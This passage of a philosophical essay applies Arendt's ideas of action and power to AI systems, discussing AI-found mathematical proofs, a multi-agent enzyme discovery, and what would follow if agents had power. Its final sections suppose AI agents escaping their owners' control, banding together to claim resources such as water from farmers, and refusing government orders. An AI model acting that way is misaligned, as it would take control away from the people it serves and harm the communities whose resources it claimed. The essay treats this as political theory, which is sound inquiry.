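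Besides the problem of copies, Ohly gives several reasons why a language model can't act. Anything that looks new in its output comes from its training data and its program. It can't share an opinion, because ChatGPT summarizes both sides when asked for its view, and a model that does take sides has calculated its answer without negotiating with anyone. When a machine speaks in a human voice, listeners can't be sure who or what is addressing them, so there is no mutual recognition. Ohly thinks two models talking to each other can't act either, because the process is the same whether a model answers another model or itself.

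The remark about ChatGPT's balance describes how companies had trained their models, and a company could easily train a partisan one. The argument from causes, by itself, would also count against people, since their words have causes in their brains and upbringing. Ohly replies that a child can develop by adapting to others only because she is already an individual. He calls this a logical point about persons, not a psychological one. If so, it explains what an individual is but gives us no way to find out whether a machine is one.

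The cashier example also creates a difficulty for Ohly. If one event can be both a payment and a meeting of free persons, a machine's sentence could presumably be both a calculation and an action. Ohly must also claim that there is nobody in the machine to recognize, and his argument about copies supports that claim better than his argument about causes does.

His warning about the political space doesn't depend on any of this. Suppose an AI system predicts that a voter will regret her choice within eight months and so stops her from voting. Ohly thinks this would destroy her freedom even if the prediction were right, because part of political freedom is making a decision that still binds us after our inclinations change. She would be no freer if the system were somebody. The system could defend its authority only by certifying its own accuracy. In a more ordinary case, an office uses ChatGPT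 to reject applications and then uses it again to answer the appeals. *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Political Subjectivity*, by Ansari and Mahdanian, likewise argues that the main danger is that technocratic decisions will replace political action.

### A new theorem and a new beginning

Ansari and Mahdanian also say that algorithms cannot "begin", because they lack lived experience, individual difference and concern for being with others. People sometimes make the simpler claim that machines produce nothing new, which once had some evidence behind it. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) notes that the mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them had already appeared in earlier papers.

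The invariant subspace problem refutes the simpler claim. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in an orderly way. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every operator maps at least one line into itself. A Hilbert space here has infinitely many dimensions, but it still has lengths and angles. For decades mathematicians wondered whether every bounded operator on such a space also maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space.

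On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed "Claude, Anthropic", that presents an operator as a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the proof on November 14 and that Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed it. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes a separate check of the formal version, which passed three proof-checking programs. The audit also lists two papers from 2023 that claimed the opposite result, so the model can't just have found the answer in the literature.

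Claude built on earlier work, much as human mathematicians build on each other's. Nine days before finding the proof, it had read a construction that OpenAI used in October for a weaker result. OpenAI kept the blocks of its operator separate, while Claude joined copies of one block through small disturbances.

All of this is consistent with Arendt. She wrote that the results of cognition join the other things people have made, and a theorem is as usable as a table even if nobody knows where it came from. She says that works of art also remain relevant without their maker's name, but that action without a "who" is meaningless. In her view, the monuments to the Unknown Soldier expressed a need to find a "who" in four years of mass slaughter.

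People are also unsure whom to credit for such results. The Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) attributes the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis to a mathematician helped by Claude, whereas Novaknown calls it Claude's proof. According to Quanta Magazine, one question mathematicians now face is whether an AI model can be a paper's co-author, or even its sole author.

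Credit for a proof leaves out what people learn about who the mathematicians are, as an earlier attempt on the invariant subspace problem shows. In January 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced at a congress in Santiago de Compostela that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. Within days somebody found a gap in the argument that Gallardo and Cowen couldn't close, so they withdrew the paper and promised to announce nothing new until other specialists had reviewed the work. Three years later they published what was still sound, including a new way to attack the problem. Their theorem was false, as we now know, but their colleagues learned something about who they were. If Claude's proof had failed, people would have learned something about the model's reliability and about Anthropic's judgment in publishing the proof.

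Claude's result has already prompted other people to begin work of their own. The mathematician Cătălin Badea, for instance, has published a walkthrough of the construction for human readers. But this doesn't show that Claude is acting with them, since a flood can also lead neighbors to organize without taking part.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of code, which no human has read. Its length brings it closer to being humanly incomprehensible, though Arendt thought the achievements of robots would be incomprehensible because they lacked a speaker. She also feared that know-how and thought might separate permanently. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but can't explain why. Likewise, a town council that received its budget in this form could vote on it but would have little to argue about.

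### Did 950 agents have power?

A single AI system may be unable to act in Arendt's sense, but for Arendt power belongs to groups, and companies now run AI agents in large numbers. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind gene editing. Constantin (2026) writes in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that one agent had spotted the repeating DNA by eye.

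How much the agents did by themselves is in dispute. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says they had "only high-level direction" from its scientists. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more closely than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic has said that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts. If Mestre is right, the discovery was mostly the work of a human group using tools.

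Even if Anthropic's account is right, the search doesn't look like power. If 950 human biologists had done the same job, they would soon have complained about the hours and found out which colleagues they could rely on. They could have refused to hand over the results until the company improved their contracts. They would have had power whether or not their employer wanted them to. Somebody started the agents for a purpose and could have stopped them, and nothing suggests that the agents could have gained power in this way.

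Other teams of agents have a similar structure. R&D World describes a product for scientists in which a coordinating agent creates specialists for individual tasks and a reviewer checks their citations and calculations. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a team of agents followed a three-part plan and finished a computer-checked proof in a little under two weeks. This is division of labor, which Arendt thought computers had only extended. The agents multiply the strength of whoever runs them. If that person used them against everybody else, they would be implements of violence, and the situation would fit Arendt's formula of One against All.

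Agents that escaped their owner's control would not necessarily have power in Arendt's sense either, because it requires people who could have parted but chose to stay together. A thousand copies of one model might all make the same choice because they reason in the same way, without having promised each other anything. They would be formidable, but Arendt's closest comparison would be the labor gang whose members feel that they have become one.

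### If agents did have power

Future agents might meet that condition, but they would need lasting memories, real differences from one another, and the ability to refuse and to keep promises without an owner's instructions. A group of such agents would have power in every respect except that its members had never been born. Arendt might still not have called this power, but that would do little to reassure people who had to deal with the agents.

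People would then face a rival power, which is a different problem from losing their own. Farmers who share a canal may lose their power without noticing if they stop meeting because an AI system divides the water. If AI agents banded together and claimed the water for themselves, the farmers would have an immediate reason to meet. Their success would depend partly on whether they still knew one another.

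Rivals can also make agreements with each other. *Artificial Persons* (2026) asks whether humans and artificial persons would live under one constitution or as two distinct groups, dealing with each other somewhat as separate peoples do, and leaves the question open. It notes that we know little about what an artificial person could reasonably reject, because we know little about what would be good for it. Two groups can bargain without this knowledge, as strangers often have, but neither would know what it was asking the other to give up.

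A government that had lost its citizens' support could seek support from such agents instead, much as unpopular regimes have relied on foreign armies. Unlike robot soldiers, the agents could refuse orders, so the government would have to keep their goodwill. This would protect citizens only if the agents cared what happened to them.
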